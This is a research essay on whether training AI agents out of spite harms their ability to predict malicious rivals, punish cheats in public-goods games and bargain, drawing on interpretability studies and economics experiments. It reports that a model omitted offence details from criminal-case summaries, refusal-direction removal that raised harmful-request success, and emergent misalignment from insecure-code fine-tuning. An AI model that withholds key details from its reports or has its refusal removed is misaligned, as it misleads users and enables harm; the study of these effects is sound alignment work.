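The main reason to expect a system without malice to be worse at predicting malicious opponents is that models seem to represent themselves and others in the same way. Marks and colleagues report that language models represent the Assistant much as they represent other characters. Some internal features are active when people in pretraining text are being secretive or sarcastic, and when researchers add these features to a model's activity, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic too. If spite works the same way, removing the features behind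 an agent's own spite might also remove part of what it uses to understand a spiteful opponent.

The overlap is only partial. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and trained classifiers to read the traits from the model's internal activity. While the model read about one character, it represented that character's trait in one form and the previous character's trait in another, almost unrelated form (the classifiers' weights had a correlation of 0.11). The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves, so the model had no special form for its own traits. None of the 15 traits was malicious, but Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar split for emotions, with nearly unrelated directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's.

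Erasing one direction might therefore leave the other intact. But the "current speaker" direction would represent the spite of whoever is writing, whether the agent or its rival. A developer who erased it everywhere could make the agent worse at reading hostile messages. Erasing it only while the agent writes should do less damage to that ability.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can hold information without using it. When they asked which character had a certain trait, the model used only one of the two forms, although both contained the answer. So even if a representation of spite survived training, the agent might not use it to predict a rival.

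### If training only selects a character

The persona account suggests that a model trained out of malice would lose little of its ability to predict malicious opponents, because a model trained to play the Assistant should still be able to simulate other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that models can even drift out of the Assistant character. Lulla and colleagues brought out dark traits in models with 36 questionnaire items, which seem too few to have taught those traits from nothing. Filtering the pretraining data could do more damage, since Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text recognised toxicity slightly better.

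However, an agent that knows how a spiteful rival would behave can still fail to predict one if it doesn't consider it possible that its rival is spiteful. Training could change how likely the agent thinks this is.

Suppose a rival is either self-interested or spiteful, and the agent starts with a 10% belief that it is spiteful. The rival then commits two hostile acts, each four times as likely from a spiteful agent as from a self-interested one. By Bayes' rule, the odds become

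spiteful : self-interested = 10 × 4 × 4 : 90 = 160 : 90

which is a 64% probability of spite. If the agent starts at zero, it stays at zero, because multiplying zero by four any number of times still gives zero.

Suppose the agent can pay 5 for a guard that would prevent a loss of 100. For simplicity, assume a spiteful rival always destroys the goods and a self-interested one never does. The guard is worth buying whenever the probability that the rival is spiteful is above 5%.

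| Belief in spite at the start | Belief after two hostile acts | Expected loss without a guard | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 64 | Yes |
| 1% | 13.9% | 13.9 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6 | No |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | No |

If 64% is the right estimate, an agent that doesn't pay will lose 59 more on average than one that does. The agent that started at zero would never pay. The agent that started at 0.1% would pay after a third hostile act, when its belief reached 6%, but the goods might be gone by then.

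A model that has read human writing is unlikely to start out giving spite zero probability, so the realistic danger is that its estimate is too low. An agent with no concept of spite could still protect itself by expecting a rival that has attacked twice to attack again. The motive matters more when circumstances change. A self-interested rival will stop attacking if the agent offers it more than it gains from the attacks, but a spiteful one may accept the offer and keep attacking. An agent that assumes all hostility is self-interested would keep making such offers.

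Developers may be able to adjust this starting belief without changing the agent's own character. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of AI users as prosocial or antisocial affected how far language models trusted and cooperated with others. Steering models along six emotion-related directions, by up to four times the natural gap between the "prosocial" and "antisocial" models, changed how much money they transferred by at most $0.13 and their belief in the description they had learned by at most 0.11 percentage points. Stronger steering had larger effects, but within this range the models' beliefs about others hardly depended on these directions.

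### Predicting people who retaliate

The closest evidence for a loss of predictive ability comes from games between people and language models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a pretrained model and a post-trained one from the same developer. They gave both models the rules of a game and the moves so far, then measured the probability each model assigned to each possible next choice. They compared these probabilities with 10,050 decisions by human players in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

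The table shows how often each kind of model gave the better predictions, after the researchers excluded pairs with unreliable results.

| Decisions | Pretrained model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

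The post-trained models predicted people's choices better than the pretrained models when the players had no history with each other. Once people could respond to how the other side had treated them, the pretrained models were far ahead. The prompt format doesn't explain this, because the pretrained models still won about five times as often when both models received identical prompts. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do.

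Shapira and colleagues think post-training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of instead of what people do. The ideal solution for DPO scales each response's probability by e^(reward ÷ β). Suppose a pretrained model gives a 30% chance that a cheated player will retaliate. If training scores retaliation 2 points below forgiveness and β is 1, the chance falls to 5.5%. Developers may want this when the model chooses its own move, but it is a mistake if the model uses the same probabilities to predict a rival.

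The researchers conclude that the models kept the relevant knowledge, because they did better on one-shot games and lotteries. That is evidence against general damage, but a model could lose only its understanding of retaliation and still predict lottery choices well. The study also examined ordinary post-training and didn't analyze spiteful decisions separately. Its results still give developers a reason to test their agents in long conflicts as well as single encounters. Developers could also use a pretrained model to forecast what rivals will do and leave the decisions to the trained agent.

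### Reasoning about other minds

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, show no comparable loss. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) took three small models and removed the internal direction that makes them refuse unsafe requests, which undoes part of their safety training. If that training had impaired theory of mind, removing the direction should have improved the models' scores. Scores on three tests changed by between −4.2 and +2.4 points, and no change was statistically significant. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), similar experiments changed scores on two such tests by −1.4 and +0.2 percentage points.

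These results are reassuring about general social reasoning, but the tests could miss a weakness specific to malice. Removing the refusal direction also leaves other effects of post-training in place, perhaps including the bias that Shapira and colleagues found.

Another result from Kim and colleagues shows that training a model in how to describe itself can also change how it judges others. Safety training discourages models from claiming to have minds. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, the models attributed more of a mind to themselves, but also to robots, animals and even things like the ocean. Their ratings for animals rose by 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Similarly, an agent that has learned never to describe itself as spiteful might become slow to call a rival spiteful. But removing one direction was enough to bring back the higher ratings, which suggests that training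 had suppressed them without removing the models' ability to give them.

### Recognising hostility and reporting it

Evidence is mixed on whether safety training makes models better or worse at recognising hate speech. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) concluded that alignment made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs. In the more recent *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that models with heavier safety training classified hate speech correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" models, though they warn that safety training may not be the only cause of the difference. All the models they tested had trouble with irony, which matters here because a spiteful rival may write politely.

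A model can also recognise harm without refusing to help with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. This fits the earlier finding that models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning stopped them from refusing. Training that changes what an agent is willing to do may therefore leave its ability to recognise harm mostly intact.

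But the agent also has to report what it recognises. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined summaries of criminal cases. The original model sanitised 12.3% of its summaries, sometimes leaving out crucial details of the offence. After the researchers removed its tendency to refuse, the figure fell to 3.7%, so the model had been able to include the details all along. But the same change raised the success rate of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%, so it isn't a safe general remedy.

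Such omissions could affect the trading agent's own predictions if it relies on summaries of past dealings. In the earlier example, leaving out one of the two hostile acts would lower the estimated probability of spite from 64% to 31%.

### Why poor villains don't show a lack of understanding

Language models are worse at playing villains than heroes. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave leading chat models of the time a description of each character and a scene, and asked them to play the part as an expert actor would. Another language model looked for inconsistencies with the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for each performance was

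5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × highest severity + 0.15 × number of turns

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to manipulate a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, which played villains best, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had the characters insult and threaten each other, which made them hostile but not cunning.

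Yi and colleagues attribute the failure to safety training and suggest that it reflects a limited understanding of social dynamics and psychology, but their experiment can't establish either claim. They tested only finished chat models, without the pretrained versions that would show how well each model played villains before safety training. Villains made up 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, so the models may have trained on fewer examples of them. And a model that understands manipulation but avoids depicting it could write the same clumsy scene as one that doesn't understand it.

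The scoring adds to the uncertainty because each turn earns 0.15 points. If a model wrote four fewer turns for a villain and everything else stayed the same, it would lose 0.6 points, which is about the whole gap between paragons and villains. The researchers don't report enough to tell whether this happened.

The drop also appears to be linked more to selfishness and deceit than to cruelty. Most of it came between flawed but good characters and egoists, with only another 0.09 points between egoists and villains. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.54 for deceitful characters, 3.52 for selfish ones and 3.33 for cruel ones. The few loyal villains had a higher penalty than any of these, at 3.74.

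The same ambiguity affects research on models' internal workings. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) could not extract an "evil" direction from one model because the model failed to produce the evil sample replies that the method required. That failure doesn't show whether the model could recognise evil in someone else. Researchers could test this by showing a model two versions of a scene and asking which better fits a manipulative character. If the model chose well but wrote such characters poorly, its writing would understate its ability to recognise manipulation.

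### When harmful training blurs the characters

Training a model to be harmful can also make it worse at telling characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. Each model then answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It answered every question ten times, rating its agreement from 0 to 5.

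Training on insecure code raised the share of extreme answers (0s and 5s) from GPT-4o from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. A measure of how stable a character's answers were fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a deterioration in the machinery a model uses to represent different characters. They looked for it inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, by measuring how many independent directions the differences between 1,000 characters occupied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each direction, the effective number of directions is

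(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure is 4 when four directions have equal variation, but only 1.7 when one of them has nine times as much variation as each of the others. In the network's last layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after training on secure code, but averaged over all layers the difference was only half a percentage point.

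The misaligned models still rated care and fairness highly, while the original models rated both low when they played toxic characters. This difference complicates the idea that fine-tuning merely swaps one character for another, because models that had simply adopted a toxic character should have answered much like the original models playing one.

Nobody has run the same test after anti-malevolence training. Since even training on secure code made characters much less stable, some of the damage probably comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind. Training the trading agent on thousands of fair settlements could do similar damage. However, the questionnaires measure how a model plays a character, and a model that plays a tour guide inconsistently may still predict well what a real tour guide would do.

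### An experiment that could settle the question

To measure the effect of anti-malevolence training, researchers could give one copy of a model that training and compare it with a copy given the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. To measure the effect of erasing the concept of spite, they could erase the direction for spite in a third copy and a random direction in a fourth, then compare those two.

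Each copy would then play against simple programs whose motives the researchers had chosen. Some would maximise their own profit, some would hurt their opponent only in retaliation, and others would give up some of their own profit to hurt their opponent. The researchers would know how common each type was and how it behaved, so they could calculate the correct probability of spite after every move and compare it with the copy's estimate. They would need to include plenty of harmless opponents to detect false alarms, because a copy that rated every opponent as spiteful would still identify all the spiteful ones.

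The estimates would show what kind of mistake a copy was making. In the earlier example, the log-odds of spite after n hostile acts are

−2.20 + 1.39n

where −2.20 comes from the 10% starting belief and 1.39 from each act being four times as likely under spite. A copy that was too trusting at first would start lower but rise at the same rate. Telling it how common spiteful rivals are might be enough to correct this. If its estimates rose too slowly, it would be failing to connect hostile acts with spite, which would be closer to losing the concept.

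The researchers would also let each copy buy protection, to test whether it was unable to predict spite or only reluctant to. A copy that denied its rival was spiteful but paid for a guard at the right moments would probably understand more than it admitted. If a copy also failed to buy protection, the researchers could show it a few worked examples from a different game. Rapid improvement would suggest that it had kept the ability. They could then let it offer the rival compensation, to see whether it expected the offer to work on a profit-seeking rival but not on a spiteful one. Finally, they would ask it to play a spiteful trader and check whether poor performance went with poor predictions.

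If anti-malevolence training did make predictions worse, developers could adapt an idea from Costa and Vicente. They propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. Developers could train the trading agent against spite while penalising any change in how accurately it predicts spiteful rivals.

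## Losing the willingness to punish those who break norms

An agent must be willing to punish cheats as well as able to recognise them. Punishing someone who broke a cooperative rule looks like spite from the outside, because in both cases an agent gives something up to make another agent worse off. Training that makes an agent reluctant to do this could remove its spite but also leave it easy to exploit.

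### How a costly fine can protect cooperation

Four trading agents each have 20 units and can pay any part of this into a shared fund that guards their warehouses. Every unit in the fund is worth 0.4 units to each agent, including any that paid nothing. Each agent ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 units if all four pay in everything, and 20 if nobody pays.

An agent does best by letting the others pay. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider earns

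20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44

and the cooperators earn 24 each. Now let the agents fine one another, so that each unit an agent spends takes 3 units from its target. If every cooperator spends 2, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26. It would have earned 32 by contributing, so cheating no longer pays.

The fines leave each cooperator with 22 and cut the group's total from 116 to 92. They help the group only if they change behavior in later rounds. If the free rider starts to contribute, the total rises to 128 per round, 12 more than before the fines, so after two such rounds the group has recovered the 24 units it lost.

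Each cooperator would still rather leave the fining to others. If one of them declines, the free rider loses only 12 and earns 32, the same as it would have earned by contributing. The other two could make up the difference by spending 3 each. A lone enforcer would have to spend 5 and end up with 19, less than if nobody had contributed. So if anti-malevolence training makes some agents unwilling to fine free riders, the burden on the rest grows quickly.

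A developer who penalised every act of paying to harm another agent would also penalise these fines. Scoring agents on their own earnings removes one incentive for spite but doesn't protect enforcement, because a cooperator that doesn't fine earns 24 in that round while its partners earn 22. Training would have to run over enough rounds for a fine's benefits to show up in the enforcer's own score.

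### What happens when people can punish

Economists have run this game with people many times. Elster (2005) discusses what Fehr and Gächter (2002) called "altruistic punishment." If A pays to punish B for cheating, and B later cooperates with C, A's payment has benefited C. Elster notes that the punishment is then altruistic in its consequences, whatever A's motive.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports, citing Fehr and Gächter's work and a later study, that final-round contributions rose from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20 once people could punish.

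The later *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the same payoffs as the example above, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds and never learned who had fined whom. The table shows average contributions in four of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
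| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment had no significant effect on cooperation in five of the 16 cities. The main reason seems to be antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as you did. It occurred in every city, but in some, people fined such players as heavily as they fined free riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Cities with a lot of it had also cooperated less from the first round, before anyone had been fined, so the correlation overstates its effect. But among groups that started at the same level, those with more antisocial punishment still contributed less later.

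Some of the punishment of high contributors was revenge. People who had just been fined tended to fine high contributors more in the next round, and the effect was clear in seven cities. They didn't know who had fined them, but they could guess. According to the *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, a low contributor who assumed that the punisher had contributed more would have been right about 90% of the time in the more cooperative cities and 75% of the time in the less cooperative ones.

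Retaliation can wipe out all the gains from cooperation. If the free rider in the example responds to its fine by spending 2 units to punish each cooperator, it ends up with 20 and they end up with 16 each. The group then has 68 units, less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed.

Antisocial punishment can have motives other than spite. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players may have wanted a high contributor to give even more, while others may have resented people who made them look bad. *Who punishes?*, a reanalysis of the same data, found no city where contributing more led to more punishment overall. In Riyadh and Muscat, how much players contributed had no significant relationship with how much they were punished, so punishment there gave no one a reason to contribute more, even though it didn't single out generous players.

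### When punishment leaves a group poorer

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because fines cost both sides money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues tested this on an unusually large scale, with 7,100 people playing under 360 sets of conditions. They varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and arranged the conditions in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

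In the first wave of experiments, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second wave with new conditions, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though this smaller drop could be due to chance.

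In the guard fund, for example, the group scores 0.75 with one free rider and no fines. It scores 0.25 in the round when the cooperators impose their fines, and −0.25 if the free rider retaliates. Punishment has to prevent a lot of cheating to make up for such rounds.

The effect of punishment also varied widely around the average. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 under one set of conditions and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 under another. Communication was by far the best predictor of the effect, and punishment worked better when players could talk. Longer games helped only if players could communicate, though by simple arithmetic fines should be worthwhile in longer games. The researchers suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its fines.

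People are poor judges of when punishment will help. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the second wave of their experiment, and none did as well as a statistical model trained on the first wave. Developers who rely on intuition to decide when an agent should punish may do no better.

These results make the loss of punishment look less serious. In many of the conditions Alsobay and colleagues tested, groups would have been richer if no one had punished. But the costs they measured include human revenge and badly aimed fines, which a well-designed agent might avoid. One of the researchers, Abdullah Almaatouq, also warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these simple games differ greatly from real settings.

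### People punish even when it cannot deter

Evidence from humans suggests that the motives for punishment are hard to separate, so developers may struggle to keep the desire to improve later behaviour while training away the rest. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) had groups of three play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously, and then let each player punish the others. Since the players would not meet again, a fine could not improve anyone's behaviour towards the punisher.

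The researchers also varied how many tokens the target lost for each token a player spent on punishment. In one version, a defector lost 2.5 tokens and a cooperator lost 3.3. In the other, either lost only 1. The table shows the share of players who punished.

| Who punished whom | 1 token removes 2.5 or 3.3 | 1 token removes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
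| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |

The defectors look like players who wanted to come out ahead. In the model of spite from the first section, where β measures how spiteful a player is, paying 1 to remove *f* changes the player's effective payoff by

−1 + βf

With *f* at 2.5, punishing is worthwhile for any β above 0.4. With *f* at 1, it is never worthwhile if β is below 1, because the punisher and the target lose the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. The defectors almost entirely stopped punishing when it could no longer widen the gap.

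Most of the cooperators still punished defectors when punishment was less effective. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from each defector in both versions, so they spent roughly 2.5 times as much in the less effective one. They couldn't have been trying to reduce inequality in that version, since punishing left it unchanged. Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was retaliation, a desire to harm people who had acted unfairly.

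They call only the defectors' punishment spiteful. Macé and colleagues would also count retaliation for its own sake as spite, so the people who punished cheats most reliably seem to have had a motive that anti-malevolence training would try to remove.

*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, by economists at Harvard and MIT, provides similar evidence. In their experiment, people paid to punish others even though nobody would see the punishment until the session ended. Players kept cooperating anyway, perhaps because they correctly expected that shirkers would be punished. Punishment can deter people who expect it, even when it comes too late for anyone to learn from it.

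### Keeping deterrence without vengefulness

Macé and colleagues want to avoid reinforcing vengefulness in AI systems without making them incapable of deterrence, and they leave to future work which punishment policies would achieve this. They think it fairly clear that an AI system shouldn't punish because it wants the offender to suffer a loss. It is harder to work out which punishments deterrence requires.

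In continuing relationships, an agent has plenty of reason to punish without being vengeful. Suppose one agent's fine of 2 units would be enough to make a free rider contribute from then on, which would raise that agent's earnings by 8 in each later round. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts another δ ÷ (1 − δ) rounds on average. The fine pays for itself if

8 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) > 2

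which is true whenever δ is above 0.2. Even an agent that cares only about its own earnings should be willing to punish here, provided that it can see the connection.

When agents know which round is the last, one that punishes only to improve later behaviour won't punish in that round, so others can safely cheat then. If everyone will cheat in the last round whatever happens, punishing in the round before achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Vengefulness prevents this collapse because a vengeful agent will punish whether or not it gains anything.

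Macé and colleagues also mention "updateless" punishment, where an agent sticks to a policy of carrying out whatever punishments it would have been best to commit to in advance, even once they no longer bring any benefit. This could preserve deterrence in the last round without any wish to harm the offender. But they think it may be difficult to train, especially in systems that developers don't control well. It also works only if others expect the agent to follow through, an expectation that matters in two-party bargaining too.

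### How language-model agents punish

Experiments on how willing language models are to punish have had mixed results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a similar game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. Agents in the first group received 20 extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token could raise another agent's earnings by 1 or lower them by 3.

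In a comparable experiment, people had punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models, all now superseded, ranged from 0.00 punishments per reward for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini. Llama-3.3-70B almost never punished, yet its agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence and suggest that they may simply have favoured positive interactions.

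The low ratios don't show that these models would have left a free rider unpunished. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B played only with copies of themselves, and none of those copies contributed 5 tokens or less, so they had little to punish. Free riding was common among copies of o1-mini, but they chose the group that allowed punishment only 28% of the time. To learn how a cooperative model treats a free rider, researchers would have to add a free rider to its group.

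Rewards may also be an unreliable substitute for punishment. A group has to keep providing them to maintain cooperation, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses no resources while everyone cooperates.

Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in the game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Adding punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three models fined high contributors more than low ones, while the largest tended to fine low contributors.

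This looks like antisocial punishment, but it doesn't seem to be revenge. Whether a model had just been fined barely predicted how much it fined others in the next round. In two of the three models, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Calling the fines "punishment", "deductions", "fees" or "points" made no consistent difference. Teo suggests that the models may have reacted to whichever contribution stood out, so their fines may reflect a poor grasp of the game rather than a wish to hurt cooperators.

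Models may be more willing to punish when the wrongdoing is obvious. In *Outraged AI* (2025), one player decides how to split 30 points with another while a language model watches. The model has 10 points and can give up some of them, up to 9 depending on the trial, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The study concludes that models put emotion ahead of their own losses when they enforce fairness. If so, they resemble the retaliating cooperators more than someone who punishes as a calculated deterrent. However, the model can only accept the split or wipe out the first player's earnings, so the task can't show whether it would choose a proportionate fine.

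Instructions also complicate the comparison. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt for a game with punishment gives each agent the sole objective of maximising its personal score. An agent that follows this instruction has no reason to punish in the last round, even if it would otherwise have done so. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, so their experiment is a better guide to how models behave by default.

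### Whether training makes agents easier to exploit

No published experiment appears to have trained a model against spite and then checked whether it still punishes cheats. The nearest work concerns other kinds of training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices a self-interested or a moral player would make in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its training data covered cooperation but not costly sanctions. Teo found that post-trained models initially contribute more than their pretrained counterparts. But the comparison of games with and without punishment included only post-trained models, so it can't show whether post-training changed their willingness to punish.

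Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models to expect others to respond in ways people approve of. If so, it may also make the models' own responses to cheating milder. This is an indirect reason for concern, since a model can underestimate how much other people retaliate and still be willing to punish cheaters itself.

Taylor raises the opposite question of when training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. Fixing either problem could worsen the other. A developer who finds that an agent has become too easy to exploit might train it to stand up for itself, which could bring back the vengefulness that earlier training had reduced.

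Researchers could test this directly with the guard fund by placing three copies of a model in a group with a simple program that contributes nothing until it loses more than 12 units in one round, and contributes everything after that. If the copies contribute fully and each spends 2 on a fine in the first of ten rounds, each earns 22 + 9 × 32 = 310. If they contribute fully but never punish, each earns 240 and the free rider earns 440. Comparing copies trained against spite with copies given the same amount of unrelated training would show how much the anti-spite training reduced their earnings.

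If the harm turned out to be serious, developers could change the training examples. Preference training that always marks punishment as the worse reply teaches an agent not to punish. Developers could add pairs in which a moderate fine is better than doing nothing, and others in which doing nothing is better than a pointless fine. They could also use the method applied to GPT-4o and calculate the best choices for an agent that values its own future earnings and gains nothing from another's loss. In a continuing game, those choices would include some fines.

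### Telling enforcement from spite

Researchers can tell the motives apart by changing what a punishment can achieve. The table shows what agents with four different motives would do, assuming that an agent gives up little by punishing. In both last-round tests, the target has cheated and will never meet the agent again.

| Motive | Last round, players knew about punishment | Last round, punishment is a secret surprise | Target contributed fully |
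|---|---|---|---|
| To improve the target's later behaviour | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish |
| To follow a policy that deters | Punishes | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish |
| Vengefulness | Punishes | Punishes | Doesn't punish |
| General spite | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |

An agent that punishes in an ordinary last round may be vengeful, or it may be following a deterrent policy. The human experiments have the same ambiguity, because players knew in advance that others could punish them. In the surprise version, the target chooses without knowing that punishment is possible and never finds out that it happened. No policy could have deterred the target, so an agent that still pays to punish probably wants the target to lose. This is easier to arrange with AI agents than with people because researchers control everything each agent sees.

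Changing how much each unit spent on punishment takes from the target helps to identify an agent that wants to finish ahead. When each unit spent takes only one unit from the target, such an agent should stop punishing, as the defectors did in the experiment by Falk and colleagues, but a vengeful agent might continue.

Proportionality is a less reliable sign than it seems. For deterrence, the right size of a fine depends on how often cheats get caught. Free riding in the guard fund gains 12 units, so if the others detect it with probability *q*, the fine has to exceed

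12 ÷ q

The fine needed to deter free riding is 12 units if it is always detected, 24 if it is detected half the time, and 48 if it is detected a quarter of the time, which is more than the free rider's entire earnings. Deterrence may therefore require a harsh fine, while a vengeful agent may choose one that matches the offence. Macé and colleagues quote evidence that people deciding how severely to punish pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another. A better test would keep the offence the same and vary the chance of detection. Fines that rise as detection gets harder would suggest deterrence, while fines that stay the same would suggest retribution.

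Tests of whether an agent punishes only violators should also check that the agent understands the game. Some of the Qwen models would have failed such a punishment test without showing any sign of malice. Evaluators could ask the agent who contributed least and what each fine would do before looking at its choices. An agent that answers correctly and still pays to fine the most generous player is much more worrying than one that has confused the players.

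Running the tests before and after anti-malevolence training would show what the training had changed. Ideally, the agent would still punish cheaters about as often in continuing games but stop punishing them in the surprise version. If punishment fell in both, the training would have taught the agent to avoid punishment in general.

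## Weaker bargaining when others know an AI is not spiteful

Giving up spite can weaken an agent's position even when nobody has broken a rule. In a negotiation, it helps if the other side believes that a bad offer will end the talks, even though ending them leaves both sides with nothing. An agent that would welcome the other side's loss can make this threat believable, but one that cares only about its own profit has trouble doing so.

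The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general idea in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he repeats its central claim, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A seller who cannot go below a certain price often gets that price, because the buyer gains nothing by pushing further.

Another economist, Robert Frank, argued that emotions can bind people in this way. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses the example of blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing, but people will trust someone they know blushes when lying. Frank's 1988 book *Passions within Reason* extends the argument to anger. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, anger makes people punish a cheat when, thinking calmly, they would decide it wasn't worth it.

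### How spite can win a better offer

Economists study this kind of bargaining with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing.

Suppose a rival proposes how to split a profit of 1 with the trading agent. The agent would get x and the rival would keep 1 − x. If the agent is spiteful, it values this outcome at

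x − s(1 − x)

where s measures its spite, like β in the first section. Rejecting the offer is worth 0, so the agent accepts only if

x ≥ s ÷ (1 + s)

The smallest acceptable offer is one third when s is 0.5 and one half when s is 1. An agent with no spite will accept any offer.

A rival that knows s will offer only the minimum the agent will accept. The agent with s at 0.5 therefore gets a third of the profit, while the agent without spite gets almost nothing. The rival offers a third because it knows the spiteful agent would really prefer no deal to a smaller share, such as a fifth, and keeping two thirds is better than keeping nothing.

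People don't quite follow this formula. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that people reject unequal offers less often when a computer generates them, or when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. A person with a fixed s would reject the same offers in every case. Most people seem closer to the vengeful agent, which can get the same third of the profit, so the bargaining advantage doesn't require general spite.

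### What it costs when the rival doesn't know

Suppose the rival doesn't know s and offers 0.25. An agent with s = 0.5 values this at 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125, so it rejects the offer and destroys the whole profit. The agent loses 0.25 and the rival loses 0.75.

The table compares three agents whose rivals know s half the time and offer 0.25 the rest of the time.

| Spite (s) | Earnings if the rival knows | Earnings if it doesn't | Average | Deals lost |
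|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.167 | 50% |

The most spiteful agent does better than the one without spite, but it destroys half of its deals. It would do worse than the unspiteful agent if rivals knew about its spite less than 43% of the time. The moderately spiteful agent does best here because the lowest offer it accepts happens to match what uninformed rivals offer.

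More general models give similar results. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, found that irrational toughness wins better bargains but causes more wasteful conflict. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, identified a class of bargaining procedures that lead a population to become moderately tough. Frank was aware of the costs too. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, his *Passions within Reason* opens with members of the Hatfield family massacring some of the McCoys in revenge, which only led to more revenge.

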